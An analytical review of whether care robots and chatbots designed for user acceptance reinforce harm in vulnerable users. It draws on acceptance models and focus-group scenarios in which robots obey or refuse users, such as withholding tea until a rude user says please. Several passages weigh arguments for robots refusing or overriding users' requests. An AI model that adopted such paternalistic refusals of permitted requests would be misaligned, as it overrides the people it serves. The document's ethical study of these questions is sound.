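# Whether designs optimised for user acceptance reinforce harmful behaviour in vulnerable users

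## What designing for acceptance means and who can be harmed by it

Acceptance is a user's willingness to take up a system and go on using it. Acceptance-optimised design means choosing a system's features, or training its replies, because they raise that willingness. Most makers of consumer technology do some of this. Makers of care robots and chatbots do it with users who may be old, ill, very young, lonely or in crisis. The worry is that what makes a machine likeable to such people can also reinforce harmful behaviour, that is, make it more frequent, stronger or harder to give up. (The word has its everyday meaning here and does not refer to reinforcement learning, the training method.)

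The question concerns four kinds of system: care robots, robot pets, companion chatbots and general assistants. A care robot helps an older, ill or disabled person with tasks, health routines or company. One example is RobuLAB 10, a wheeled platform with a touch screen and voice control, which Pino, Boulay and colleagues demonstrated to older people in Paris for their 2015 paper, *Are we ready for robots that care for us?* In their scenarios, a robot reminded an 81-year-old man to take his medicine and raised the alarm if he fell. The best-known robot pet is Paro, modelled on a baby harp seal, which care staff use mainly to calm people with dementia and encourage them to socialise. A companion chatbot is a conversational program that people use mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. One example is Replika, an app whose users create the character they talk to. People use general assistants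 such as ChatGPT for homework and code, but also to talk about their marriages, symptoms and distress.

### How researchers and companies measure acceptance

The standard questionnaire comes from office computing. *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems* (Davis, 1985) proposed the Technology Acceptance Model, or TAM, to explain how a system's characteristics affect people's acceptance of it. TAM rests on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which a person believes a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is the degree to which they believe using it would be free of effort. In the model, the system's features shape these beliefs, which shape the person's intention to use the system, and that intention leads to use.

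Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, wrote six questionnaire items each for perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, and tested them on 152 users of four programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with self-reported use and at 0.85 with expected future use, while perceived ease of use correlated at 0.45 and 0.59. All four correlations are between people's own reports, and behaviour is harder to predict. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, asked 107 people about their intentions after a one-hour introduction to a system. Those intentions correlated at only 0.35 with use fourteen weeks later, accounting for about 12% of the variation in use.

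Older people at home have no job performance to improve, and a robot with a face is unlike a spreadsheet. Heerink (2010), in *Assessing acceptance of assistive social robots by aging adults*, first tested a model derived from TAM on 72 older people who had talked with iCat, a robot with a cat's face, or Annie, a woman on a screen. The model explained an average of 47% of the variation in intention to use the system across the two groups. He then added constructs related to company and pleasure. Each construct is a variable built from several questionnaire items, which participants answered on a five-point scale. He named the result the Almere model, after the Dutch city where he ran most of the experiments.

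The table gives its constructs and the coefficients that Heerink fitted to pooled data from 188 people in four experiments. Each coefficient is how many standard deviations the predicted quantity rises when the construct rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay constant.

| Construct | What the user reports | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | The system would improve my daily activities | Intention 0.43 |
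| Perceived ease of use | Using it would take no effort | Intention 0.35; usefulness 0.40 |
| Attitude | Good or bad feelings about using it | Intention 0.33; usefulness 0.27 |
| Perceived enjoyment | Pleasure in using it | Intention 0.13; ease of use 0.43 |
| Perceived sociability | It behaves sociably | Enjoyment 0.60; social presence 0.49 |
| Social presence | A sense of dealing with a social being | Enjoyment 0.15 |
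| Trust | It is honest and reliable | Sociability 0.39; no reliable effect on intention |
| Perceived adaptivity | It adjusts to my changing needs | Usefulness 0.29 |
| Anxiety (high score = little anxiety) | Fear or unease when using it | Ease of use 0.14; no reliable effect on usefulness |
| Social influence | What people who matter to me would think | No reliable effect on intention or use |
| Facilitating conditions | I have the help and equipment I need | No reliable effect on use |
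| Intention to use | I plan to use it in the coming days | Minutes of use 0.58 (60 people only) |

Leaving out the terms with no reliable effect, the core of the model comes to two lines:

intention ≈ 0.43 × usefulness + 0.35 × ease of use + 0.33 × attitude + 0.13 × enjoyment

use ≈ 0.58 × intention

The second line rests on two small trials. In one, 30 older people played with iCat for about three minutes, filled in the questionnaire, and could then use the robot in a tearoom for a week. They used it for 163 minutes in total, and two never went back to it. In the other, 30 people had Steffie, a talking on-screen guide to things like e-mail and ticket machines, on their home computers for ten days and used it for 34 minutes on average. *Assessing acceptance of assistive social agent technology by older adults* (Heerink, Kröse and colleagues, 2010), the journal version of the work, puts the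 share of variation explained at 59–79% for intention and 49–59% for actual use. When Heerink pooled the tearoom and home trials, the share for use fell to 29%. Tested as a whole on the 188 people, the model scored 0.79 on a fit index where researchers look for something near 0.90. Heerink raised the score to 0.96 by adding four links based on statistics from those same people, so the higher score is not an independent check of the model.

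Neither TAM nor the Almere model includes a variable for the user's welfare. Perceived usefulness is the closest, but it is a belief, and people in the tearoom trial formed it in three minutes. A woman whose robot had taken the place of her daughter's visits could still rate it highly on every construct in the table. Agreeing that the robot sometimes seems to have real feelings raises the score for social presence, and agreeing to follow its advice raises the score for trust, whether or not the advice is good.

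Predicting use is a reasonable aim for a model, but problems start when acceptance, which is easy to measure, becomes a proxy for the outcome that matters. Heerink's table of earlier user studies shows signs of this. It marks a study with a plus sign if the robot improved people's health or wellbeing, but also if people simply received it well.

Chatbot companies seldom need a questionnaire, because they can collect data as people use the product. Users rate replies with a thumb up or down, or pick the better of two. The servers record session length in minutes or messages, and return visits, usually as the share of new users who are back after a day, a week or a month. A company can give two versions of a chatbot to two random groups and keep the version with the better figures. It can also use preference training to adjust the model towards replies that people rate higher. Each of these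 figures can mean different things. A long session may be a good conversation, or the user may be struggling to get a straight answer. Someone who returns every night may have found a useful habit or may have nobody else to talk to. Heerink had a minor version of this problem in the tearoom, where some people logged out after every menu item and others stayed logged in, so he counted minutes instead of sessions.

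### What counts as harm, and who is vulnerable

Harmful behaviour covers wrongs to others, harm to oneself and dependence. Users wrong others when they bully a colleague with a message the assistant drafted, or cut off a sister who was in the right. They harm themselves when they stop their medication, starve or injure themselves. Dependence is reliance that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces abilities, people or activities the user needs. Someone who wears a hearing aid every waking hour is better off for it and is not dependent in this sense. *Technology Acceptance in Socially Assistive Robots* (He, He and Liu, 2022) reviewed 35 studies and reports that some older adults opposed robots because they expected to lose abilities and contact with their families. It also lists "developing dependence", which would look like success in a usage log, among the reasons why people's view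 of a robot may change as they use it.

A vulnerable user is someone a system can harm more easily than most people. The cause may be a lasting trait, such as dementia or chronic illness, or a temporary circumstance, such as a bereavement, a manic episode or a week without sleep. People of sound mind and fair health may also be vulnerable because they have no alternative to the system, for example if they have no visitors and a long wait for a therapist. Some of these causes are harder to detect than others. A date of birth or a diagnosis can flag some lasting traits, but a crisis shows, if at all, only in what the user types at the time, and a lack of alternatives may leave no trace in the system's data.

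Acceptance studies tend to miss the most vulnerable people. Heerink asked staff and students to approach only people whose mental condition would let them cope with a questionnaire, and he notes that his volunteers were probably already curious about new technology.

### Do people who need care want robots, or have they no choice?

Most people say they would rather have a human carer. In *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (2023), Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues examined whether people who already need care agree, using an online sample of 1,273 Americans in June 2020. Participants imagined that they unexpectedly needed nursing care and had to move into a care facility. The researchers randomly assigned whether a human or a robot was in charge of the ward, and whether the move came tomorrow or in 25 years. Participants then read one scene in which the carer helped them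 wash and another in which the carer brought a glass of water and nudged them to drink, and rated their comfort in each from 0 to 6.

Robots received an average rating of 3.71 and humans 4.39. The date of the move made no difference. The gap was unexpectedly smaller for washing (0.56) than for the glass of water (0.78), perhaps because people feel less shame with a machine. Among the 114 participants who said they needed nursing care at the time, the gap disappeared. In the regressions, people without care needs rated the robot 0.63 points lower than the human for washing and 0.89 lower for the water, while people with care needs rated it a negligible 0.05 and 0.12 points higher.

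The result is uncertain because only 57 care-dependent people read about each kind of carer, so a true difference of about half a point in either direction would still fit the data. The care-dependent participants were all able to fill in an online survey, and nearly three quarters were men, although the full sample was mostly women. Participants only read descriptions, and none met a robot. The researchers could not say why the two groups differed. They suggest that people in care may see more use in assistive machines, and that they may compare the robot with the human care they know, including its delays, while everyone else compares it with an ideal.

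Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Technology in the Care of Older Persons*, point out that acceptance may also reflect the lack of a human to do the caring. People who have learned to be content with whatever help they get would rate robot and human carers similarly, and both fairly high, which is roughly what the care-dependent participants did. The survey cannot rule this out, because its story assigned everyone a carer without giving them a choice. Results may differ when people can choose. Schönmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Hoppe and colleagues in which participants chose between a human and a robot for help with daily living. They generally preferred the robot, but those who rated their own health as "not good" preferred the human.

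The survey is evidence that people who need care are much less averse to care robots, but not that the robots would benefit them. To find out whether people accept the robots because they benefit from them or because they lack alternatives, researchers would have to offer decent human care alongside the robot, record which one people choose, and then track how they fare.

It also matters whose acceptance is measured. Wangmo and colleagues interviewed 1,211 Swiss adults by telephone, fewer than a quarter of whom were 65 or over. They were more willing to accept robots for practical help than for company, and the best predictor of their answers was the belief that robots would reduce caregiving stress. Reducing that stress is a real benefit, but much of it goes to the carer.

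### The case for acceptance

A device can't help people if they don't use it. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw made this point about office computers, and He and colleagues make it about care robots. *Acceptance of technologies for aging in place*, a survey of 1,296 older people in the Netherlands, begins by noting that home care technology has spread much more slowly than expected, and that people in the field blame a lack of attention to acceptance and users' needs.

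Designing for acceptance can also mean listening to users. In Heerink's early sessions, older people kept turning the robot down, saying they could still remember things perfectly well. Most of those who said this had mild dementia. They became willing to try the robot when the researchers explained that users could switch off any function they did not yet need, or that the robot could do so itself. The concept of perceived adaptivity in the Almere model comes from these sessions, and it is hard to see how it could harm users.

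Respect for users' judgment also matters. Someone who would rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger may have thought about it for years, and a healthy ethicist is badly placed to tell her she is wrong. Schönmann and colleagues argue that people are poor at predicting what they will want once they are ill, so advice on care robots should draw on the attitudes of those who would live with them. A designer who removes every likeable feature for the user's own good overrides her judgment, possibly for a bad reason.

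But this argument supports only a considered choice, made by someone who knows what the machine does, has alternatives, and would stand by the decision later. A rating given after three minutes, or a thumbs-up at two in the morning, may or may not reflect such a choice.

### From a liked feature to a harm

Acceptance-optimised design reinforces harm only if four things are true: a feature raises acceptance, designers keep it for that reason, it changes what the user does, and the change is harmful. In an invented example, a robot reminds a man to take his tablets but drops the matter when he says "later". People like it better than a robot that insists, so the manufacturer keeps it that way. The man misses more doses, and his health suffers.

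Showing that the feature raises acceptance requires an experiment in which only that feature varies. Correlations like those in the Almere table are suggestive at best. Multiplying the coefficients along every route from sociability to intention gives about 0.24, so people who rate a robot one standard deviation more sociable should score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on intention to use it. But people gave all those answers in one sitting, and someone in a good mood may rate everything higher. Heerink ran the necessary experiment with the first 72 participants, half of whom met a more sociable version of iCat or Annie and half a less sociable one. Enjoyment was higher with the more sociable version (p = 0.034), but this is weak evidence because it was one of five comparisons. Intention to use did not reliably differ.

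Finding out whether designers keep a feature because people like it requires evidence from inside their organisations, such as test results, design documents and team targets. Published research mostly shows what researchers would like designers to do. Pino and colleagues write that acceptance models may help designers to produce systems people are more likely to adopt. Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), in *Technology Acceptance Model*, describe a later version of TAM as a source of interventions for raising adoption. Schönmann and colleagues found that participants who disliked the idea of emotion in a robot were much less comfortable with robot care, and concluded that care robots should be able to express some kind of compassion. These papers recommend building what people like, but they don't establish what any manufacturer did. A feature can also survive because it is cheap or because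 nobody got round to removing it.

Measuring the effect on behaviour requires comparing people with and without the feature over weeks, preferably with random assignment. If people choose their own robot, a man who intends to skip his medication may well pick the permissive one, so his missed doses do not show whether the robot influenced him. Chat logs have the same limitation. They show that a user's conversations with a chatbot gradually became harmful, and sometimes how, but not whether the user would have come to harm anyway.

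Harm needs to be measured separately from the user's satisfaction, for example by missed doses, injuries, visits from friends, or the account of someone the user has wronged. It also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. An easygoing robot may look bad compared with one that insists the user take their tablets. But if the user would stop using the insistent robot within two weeks, the easygoing one may be the reason they take any tablets at all.

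The claim about vulnerable users also requires a comparison showing that they fare worse than other people, which acceptance research is poorly placed to provide. Heerink tested whether age, gender, education or computer experience altered the relations in his model and found no significant effect in the pooled data from the tearoom and the homes. But he was unlikely to detect one with 60 participants, all of them well enough to fill in a questionnaire.

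## Care robots that carry out harmful requests

Of the features users like in a care robot, obedience is the easiest to link to harm. A robot that does what its owner says, immediately and without comment, is pleasant to have around. It will also bring an alcoholic another drink, respond to shouting as promptly as to a polite request, and spare a woman the short walks that keep her mobile. It can do all this without malfunctioning, and the owner may be pleased with it throughout.

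Most of the evidence on how people judge such robots comes from ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded research project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot 3 for older people living alone. Care-O-bot can move around a home, fetch things with its arm, give reminders and connect its user to the internet through a tablet. The intended user is still fully able to make decisions but has begun to lose strength and memory.

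In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) describe how 123 people in 21 focus groups thought a care robot should behave. Nine groups met in France, six in the Netherlands and six in the UK. Each group consisted of older people (55 in all), informal carers such as relatives and neighbours (30), or professional carers (38). They discussed four short written scenarios, each about an older person who disagrees with someone about what the robot should do. In three of them, about Nina, Louis and Marie, the robot could please its user in ways that harm the user's health, finances or relationships.

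The two philosophers wrote the scenarios to bring values into conflict, and they accept that this almost certainly biased the discussions. They and their colleagues sorted the transcripts by theme without counting opinions, so they report only that "some" or "most" participants held a view. The researchers didn't give anyone a robot to live with or observe anyone's behaviour. The study can therefore show what people would accept from a robot and their reasons, but not whether an obedient robot makes anyone drink more, walk less or treat carers worse.

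### Nina, whose robot insists on manners

Nina is 70 and has been irritable since a stroke two years ago. She shouts at her daughter, who has come to dread visiting, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her. She is usually polite to her friends. If she asks her robot for something sharply, it prompts her to say please and thank you and withholds help until she does. Nina is furious and wants a robot that does what she asks however she asks.

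At least some designers of care robots want them to do more than obey. ACCOMPANY researchers in Siena made the project's tablet sensitive to squeezing so that users could signal an urgent request, and it displayed an annoyed face if they squeezed it for trivial ones. Draper and Sorell (2014) explain in *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People* that part of the aim was to keep isolated users in touch with norms of politeness and patience.

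Older people, informal carers and professionals were divided over Nina in much the same way. Many participants suspected that the stroke had caused her rudeness and said that, if so, people should put up with it and the robot should comply. Others noticed that she managed to be polite to her friends. Some of those who thought she could control herself approved of the programming, because she would keep her cleaners and her daughter would visit more often. Some replied that rudeness doesn't hurt a machine, and one Dutch professional thought a robot would be ideal for getting rid of aggression, which assumes that the habit would not carry over to people. There was also a safety objection that a robot may not be able to tell a rude request from an urgent one, since someone in pain is likely to sound sharp.

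Participants felt most strongly about dignity. Draper, Sorell and colleagues, in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, report on the older people's groups alone. One British participant imagined having to say please and thank you to a machine "like a three year old" before it would hand over a cup of tea, and called this infantilising. A French participant thought the daughter could simply visit less often if she disliked her mother's behaviour. The Dutch groups mostly disagreed. They valued politeness much more, even towards a robot, and were much readier to let the robot correct Nina, though not all of them were. This difference may mean little, because the two Dutch groups had only ten people between them, compared with 19 in France and 26 in the UK, and one or two persuasive speakers could have produced it.

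Draper and Sorell conclude that the programming may be acceptable as part of rehabilitation. If Nina can't control her rudeness, they argue, she has not chosen it, so respecting her choices is no reason to tolerate it while her daughter suffers. If she can control it, they argue that patients who accept help with recovery are expected to cooperate, and that physiotherapists already make people do uncomfortable things for their own good. Their argument depends on Nina having agreed to have the robot and having known what it would do.

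The argument for withholding tea is more convincing if Nina can control herself. Withholding it because of a symptom of brain damage helps her only if this treatment can change the symptom, and nobody tested whether it can. The appeal to consent is also weak, because whatever Nina agreed to at the start, she is now demanding that someone reprogram the robot.

### Louis, who gambles and hides his falls

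Louis is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with his care robot's help, but he recently lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law, who already bring his food and do his laundry, took turns staying with him while he recovered. While there, they found out he plays online poker through the robot and often loses. They have taken away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame. They also want to block the poker site and have the robot alert them whenever he falls. Louis says his money is his own business and he doesn't want people rushing round every time.

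Many participants agreed with Louis about the poker. Professional carers usually did too, provided that he had the mental capacity to understand and make the decision. Others feared that he would be unable to pay his bills, and thought this could justify limiting his stakes or even his access to the site. Jenkins and Draper (2015) found in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* that some professionals suspected the family of protecting its inheritance. Older participants, by contrast, defended the family's interest in the matter. One pointed out that large debts could force Louis to sell his house, leaving his relatives to deal with the consequences.

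People's answers also depended on the role they imagined for the robot. Those who thought of it as a servant expected it to obey. One who thought of it as a kind of nurse said that a nurse wouldn't come in and suggest a game of poker. *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014) reports that participants often justified their views by giving the robot such a role, although the scenarios gave it none. A robot that refuses requests may therefore be harder to sell if it is advertised as a butler than if it is advertised as a nurse.

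There was far more agreement about the falls. Draper and Sorell report that the predominant view in every group was that the robot should summon help whether or not Louis wanted it to. Most participants would give him time to get up first, and a Dutch professional suggested waiting until he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. They would let him choose whom the robot called but not let him turn the alarm off. The groups did not settle exactly when it should sound. One British professional would have told Louis that alerts were the "bare minimum" if he wanted support to stay at home.

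Both disputes concern the same man, but most participants respected his wishes only in the first. He can change his mind the day after losing an evening to poker, but he may not be able to after a night on a cold floor.

### Marie, who no longer fetches her own drinks

Marie is 78 and has leg ulcers that heal better if she moves around. Her care robot suggests walks to the window several times a day, but she ignores the suggestions because walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling. Her nurse suggested that she go to the kitchen with the robot and let it carry the drinks back. Marie sends the robot alone and tells the nurse she is moving more.

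Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, used this scenario to ask whether a robot may refuse an order for the user's own good. They count 122 participants, one Dutch professional fewer than the other papers. Most of the older people said Marie should stay in control, even if she decided badly. They welcomed reminders to take tablets but expected to resent a machine that interrupted a good film to make them walk. They worried more about the robot refusing to fetch a drink, because Marie might go without and become dehydrated. Informal carers had the same fear. Some participants wanted a firmer robot. One, who had spent four months in a chair, said people in that position need a lot of persuasion to get up when they know it will hurt.

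Professional carers also believed in letting people decide for themselves, but they had heard clients ask why they should make an effort when a carer was there, or say that they had paid for the service and expected the carer to do the job for them. The carers thought people might take the same attitude to a robot.

Bedaf and colleagues describe how this could become a vicious circle. The care gap is their term for the difference between what a person can still do and what living alone requires. A robot is supposed to fill this gap so that the person can stay at home, and at first it does. But each time it fetches Marie a drink, she misses a walk to the kitchen. Walking less weakens her, which makes the next trip harder and gives her more reason to send the robot. The gap widens until the robot may be unable to fill it, and Marie would then have to leave her home.

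Draper and Sorell compare a device that announces every dose of medicine with one that speaks up only when the user has missed a dose. Both get the user to take her tablets, but with the first she may come to rely on the device and stop using her own memory. The second gives her a chance to remember, although it has to monitor her to detect a missed dose.

The wedge is a plausible mechanism, and the carers' experience with human help makes it more plausible. But the study did not measure anyone's strength or memory, and it is uncertain what would happen without a robot. Marie might walk to the kitchen, but she might also drink less or fall on the way. An obedient robot could even leave her with more energy for a walk she enjoys.

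Participants differed by role in whether they noticed the danger. Bedaf and colleagues report that independence came up as a topic with informal and professional carers, but not with older people. This is a problem for anyone who designs a robot by asking its future users what they want. Older participants had clear views about nagging, which they could easily picture, but a gradual loss of ability may be hard to imagine until it has happened. All the older people recruited were free of cognitive decline, and all participants outside Birmingham had already taken part in a focus group or test for the project, so the older participants were probably not the people most at risk.

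The discussions support the idea that obedience makes a robot more acceptable. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that older people will accept a robot only if they have some real control over it, and professionals expected people to turn against a robot that forced them to exercise. These are predictions, and no field study appears to have tested them by giving some older people a robot that sometimes refuses and others one that always obeys, then comparing how much they walked and drank and how many kept the robot. Without such a study, it is unclear whether a robot that occasionally refuses would help Marie or whether she would stop using it.

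### Who owns the robot that fetches the drink?

Addiction makes it harder to decide whether a care robot should obey, because a person may ask for the very thing she is trying to give up. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses to an online public poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too ill to fetch things for herself, orders her care robot to bring her a drink, though her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. In another, Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old who has had a stroke, orders junk food.

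In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said that a robot belonging to the patient should comply at least some of the time. Fewer than half said the same of a robot owned by somebody else. Almost half of those who wanted the patient's own robot to always obey said that a robot owned by somebody else should never obey. Yet when the pollsters asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, respondents split evenly.

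The drink does Emma the same damage whoever paid for the robot, so respondents were probably judging who has the right to give it orders. Several of their comments support this. One wrote that people should be able to do whatever they want with their property. If this attitude is common, a company that sells robots directly to users will face more pressure to make the robots obedient than one that leases them to hospitals, even if the users are equally ill.

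The poll is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion because its respondents selected themselves. People who answer questions on robot ethics for fun are unlikely to resemble Emma, and none of them had to watch a robot pour a drink or refuse to. Refusing can also be dangerous. A heavy drinker who stops suddenly may have seizures, so a robot that cut off her supply could do more harm than one that obeyed until a doctor had planned her withdrawal.

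### Should autonomy come before welfare?

Before the focus groups met, Sorell and Draper had proposed six values for the design of care robots. Draper and Sorell define them roughly as follows:

- autonomy, the capacity to make choices and lead one's life as one chooses
- independence, being able to act on those choices without much help
- enablement, gaining or regaining the abilities that daily life requires
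- safety, protection from sources of harm
- privacy, limits on who can find out about one's life
- social connectedness, regular contact with other people.

Draper and Sorell argued that autonomy should normally take priority when it conflicts with the other values, because they want older people to keep as much autonomy as younger people have. A man of 40 is free to smoke, gamble and ignore his doctor. If his mind is still sound at 80, it is hard to see why his age should give a robot the authority to stop him. The focus groups largely agreed, although Draper and Sorell concede that participants cared more about safety than the two had assumed when they ranked the values.

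The main alternative is to judge the robot by its user's wellbeing, but people who take this approach disagree about what wellbeing is. If it is happiness, the obedient robot does well, at least for a while, because Marie is comfortable in her chair with the cat on her lap. If it is something more objective, such as health, abilities and relationships, her contentment is not enough, and a robot that makes her walk may be better.

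Draper and Sorell cite the philosopher Robert Sparrow as wanting robots to promote happiness rather than "seemingly objective measures of welfare". But in his own essay on robots in aged care, Sparrow argues that the objective parts of welfare matter more than happiness, and that they include respect and recognition, which robots cannot give. On this view, an old person could be happy in the care of machines and still be badly off. It doesn't follow that Sparrow would want Nina's robot to teach her manners, since a robot would not be showing her respect by scolding her.

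Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh present wishes against future ones. Marie wants to stay in her chair this afternoon, but presumably she also wants to stay in her own home next year, and obeying the first wish may defeat the second. Jenkins and Draper conclude that it can be right to limit an older person's autonomy temporarily to protect it in the longer term. That allows a defender of autonomy to approve of some refusals, but it also makes the ranking less protective than it looks. Almost any interference with an old person's habits can be defended as preserving her future choices, and the person who interferes usually makes the prediction on which that defence depends.

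Declining mental capacity complicates both the autonomy-first and welfare-first positions. ACCOMPANY designed its robot for people without significant cognitive impairment, and participants repeatedly said they supported Louis or Marie only if the person was of sound mind. Putting autonomy first gives little guidance for someone with advanced dementia, who may have no considered choice to respect, while a welfare-first rule still gives an answer. But capacity usually declines gradually, and a person who can't manage her bank account may still know whether she wants tea. Somebody therefore has to decide when the robot should stop taking orders, and on which subjects. Families worried about their inheritance have a reason to make that decision early, and companies that want contented users may prefer to avoid it altogether.

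Emma's case shows that there can be doubt about a request even when the user does not have dementia. She understands what she is asking for, but addiction may have weakened her control over whether she asks. One Dutch professional defended Louis partly because he was not addicted to gambling, which suggests that the professional would have given less weight to an addict's request. A robot that receives only the request has no obvious way to tell whether the user is addicted.

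Harm to other people is a more direct problem for the autonomy ranking. Louis's daughters-in-law miss days of work because of his falls, and Nina's temper drives her cleaners away. Jenkins and Draper point out that helping an older person and helping her carers may be different things. Giving her a drink may give a relative a quiet evening but leave a nurse with a sicker patient later. They argue that carers' interests count and sometimes come first, for instance when Louis's poker threatens to leave his family with debt problems. Draper and Sorell reach a similar conclusion by arguing from autonomy. They say that someone who depends on other people's goodwill has a reason not to make unnecessary demands on it, and they think it may be acceptable to program the robot not to help its user run up debts. They do not think that carers may override a choice merely because it costs money the carers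 hoped to inherit.

If we put welfare first, we can count the daughters-in-law's interests from the start, but it is then harder to protect Louis. If three carers sleep better because he has lost his poker, his sticks and his privacy, their gain may outweigh his loss. Noel and Amanda Sharkey, two critics of care robots whom Jenkins and Draper discuss, worry that designers already focus more on improving carers' lives than the lives of the people they care for. Even if autonomy is not the supreme value, respecting it is useful here because anyone who wants to overrule Louis must then explain what harm he is doing and to whom.

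### What the participants proposed instead

The focus groups treated each scenario as a practical dispute and tried to settle it, showing little interest in ranking values.

Many assumed that the user had agreed on the robot's behaviour before it arrived. They thought that if Marie had accepted a robot that prompted her to walk, she should take some notice of it, just as a patient who consults a doctor should take the medicine. Draper and Sorell turn this into a procedure. The user would learn what the robot can do, say which functions she wants, and hear how she can refuse or withdraw her cooperation. She would live with it for a trial period, and perhaps without it for another. If she persistently ignored what she had agreed to, someone would go through the record with her and discuss whether to take the robot away.

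Getting Marie's agreement beforehand is fairer than surprising her with a robot that disobeys her, but it depends on her having had a real choice. An older participant in Hertfordshire assumed that nobody had told Marie to take the robot or go into care. An informal carer in the same county wanted users to sign that they were accepting the robot "instead of going into a care home", but people will agree to a lot to avoid that. Patients can also withdraw consent to treatment, so the agreement can't justify forcing Marie to walk. Draper and colleagues think it could justify removing the robot, even though she would then lose its company and its help with everything else.

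Participants also favoured persuasion, within limits. A robot could let Marie move her walk until after her programme, or suggest it again later. In the fourth scenario, a daughter wants her isolated father Frank to try an online fishing forum, and many participants were happy for her to encourage him as long as he could give it up. One French participant suggested pretending to open it by accident. They were less comfortable with a machine that keeps asking, because wearing someone down is a form of coercion. A respondent to the alcohol poll proposed a robot that would "reject once, twice, whatever" and then obey. This might interrupt Marie's habit without leaving her thirsty, but it is less promising for Emma, who would soon learn to ask three times.

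Encouragement can also be condescending. Draper and Sorell object to robots that coax people with "let's do it together" without first finding out why they are unwilling. Someone who is afraid of tripping may welcome company on a walk, but the same offer ignores the reason given by someone who dislikes rain.

Participants wanted a human go-between for such conversations. They doubted that any robot could explain, negotiate and judge a mood as a good carer does, and a British professional suggested that nurse and patient look through the robot's record together. Language models have made machines far better at conversation since these groups met, so this doubt now carries less weight. Many participants also thought that robots should not replace people in this role even if they could, and that objection still stands. But human go-betweens are hard to provide, because one purpose of care robots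 is to make up for a shortage of the people who would do the persuading.

The most widely supported proposal was the alarm that Louis could delay but not disable. It requires little judgment from the robot, leaves him free to get up by himself, and takes effect only when the danger is serious. Draper and Sorell would extend it to medication, so that the robot alerted someone if missed doses reached a dangerous level. But such an alarm detects emergencies, and it might never go off even if Marie became too weak over a year to reach her kitchen. To notice this decline in time, her nurse would have to see how little she walks. The robot could record this, but Draper and Sorell would not let the nurse use the record to check Marie's account without Marie's consent, and Marie has been telling the nurse that she walks more than she does.

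## Robots and assistants that match prejudice or tolerate abuse

A robot can please its users by looking and sounding the way they expect, as well as by obeying them. If people think of nurses as women and security guards as men, a manufacturer may give its nursing robot a female voice and its security robot a male one, hoping that users will accept both more readily. This practice, called stereotype matching, could strengthen the beliefs it relies on and so harm women who don't want to be treated as servants, or older people whom others already treat like children.

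### Does matching a stereotype raise acceptance?

Eyssel and Hegel (2012), in *(S)he's got the look*, showed 60 students pictures of two robot heads, one with short hair and one with long hair and more defined lips. The students rated the short-haired robot as more assertive and better suited to stereotypically male tasks, and the long-haired one as warmer and better suited to stereotypically female tasks. These ratings don't show whether the students would want to use either robot for those tasks.

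Tay, Park and colleagues (2013), in *When Stereotypes Meet Robots*, came closer to measuring acceptance. They had 40 students in Singapore meet a home security robot, controlled by a hidden operator, which reported an intruder on camera, offered to lock a door and warned that a kettle was still on. Half met "John", with a male voice, and half met "Joan", who was identical except for a female voice. On a seven-point scale, intention to use the robot averaged 5.75 for John and 5.05 for Joan, and perceived usefulness averaged 5.79 for John and 5.09 for Joan. The experiment tested only one job, so the students may have preferred male robots whatever the job.

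Tay, Jung and Park (2014), in *When stereotypes meet robots*, tested robots in healthcare and security roles with 164 people. They report that participants preferred robots whose gender fitted the job, but that a fitting personality mattered more. Matching gender to the job mainly improved how participants felt about the robot. According to Perugia and Lisy (2022), in *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, the experiment found no effect of the robot's gender on acceptance itself.

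Perugia and Lisy reviewed 35 papers, with 3,902 participants in total, in which researchers varied the gender of a humanoid robot through its voice, name, face, hair, clothes or body shape. The robot's gender had a statistically significant effect on 22 of 132 outcomes, but on none of the eight measures of acceptance or the fifteen of likeability. The clearest effects were on stereotyping, mostly in studies that used pictures. Perugia and Lisy conclude that giving a robot a gender seems to do more harm than good.

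This count covers the effects of gender alone, so it doesn't quite settle whether matching works. If people prefer a female nurse robot and a male guard robot, the two preferences can cancel out when researchers average over both jobs. Trials that looked at the fit between gender and job have had mixed results. Bryant and colleagues showed 150 people a male, female or neutral version of the humanoid robot Pepper and found that its gender made no difference to how much people trusted its competence at various jobs. Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel gave 120 people learning tasks with a robot, and participants were more willing to learn with it again when its gender did not fit the task. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which matching made people more willing to engage with a service robot, but the effect reversed when the robot made errors. Some of the newer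 studies that Perugia and Lisy added to their review did find a preference for female robots in service jobs.

The most recent trial gives little support to matching a robot's gender to its task. Grassini and Guidi (2026) showed 314 people a picture of a masculine or feminine robot, with or without a description of its personality. Participants rated the masculine robot as more suitable than the feminine one for stereotypically masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike or guarding a home (4.78 against 4.29 out of 7). The robot's gender made no difference to its suitability for feminine tasks, which included looking after elderly people, or to its acceptability, which covered trust, wanting to interact with the robot and accepting its help.

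Matching therefore seems an unreliable way to raise acceptance, at least among the people in these experiments. No sample in Perugia and Lisy's review had a reported average age much above 40, and older people might hold more traditional views about who should nurse them.

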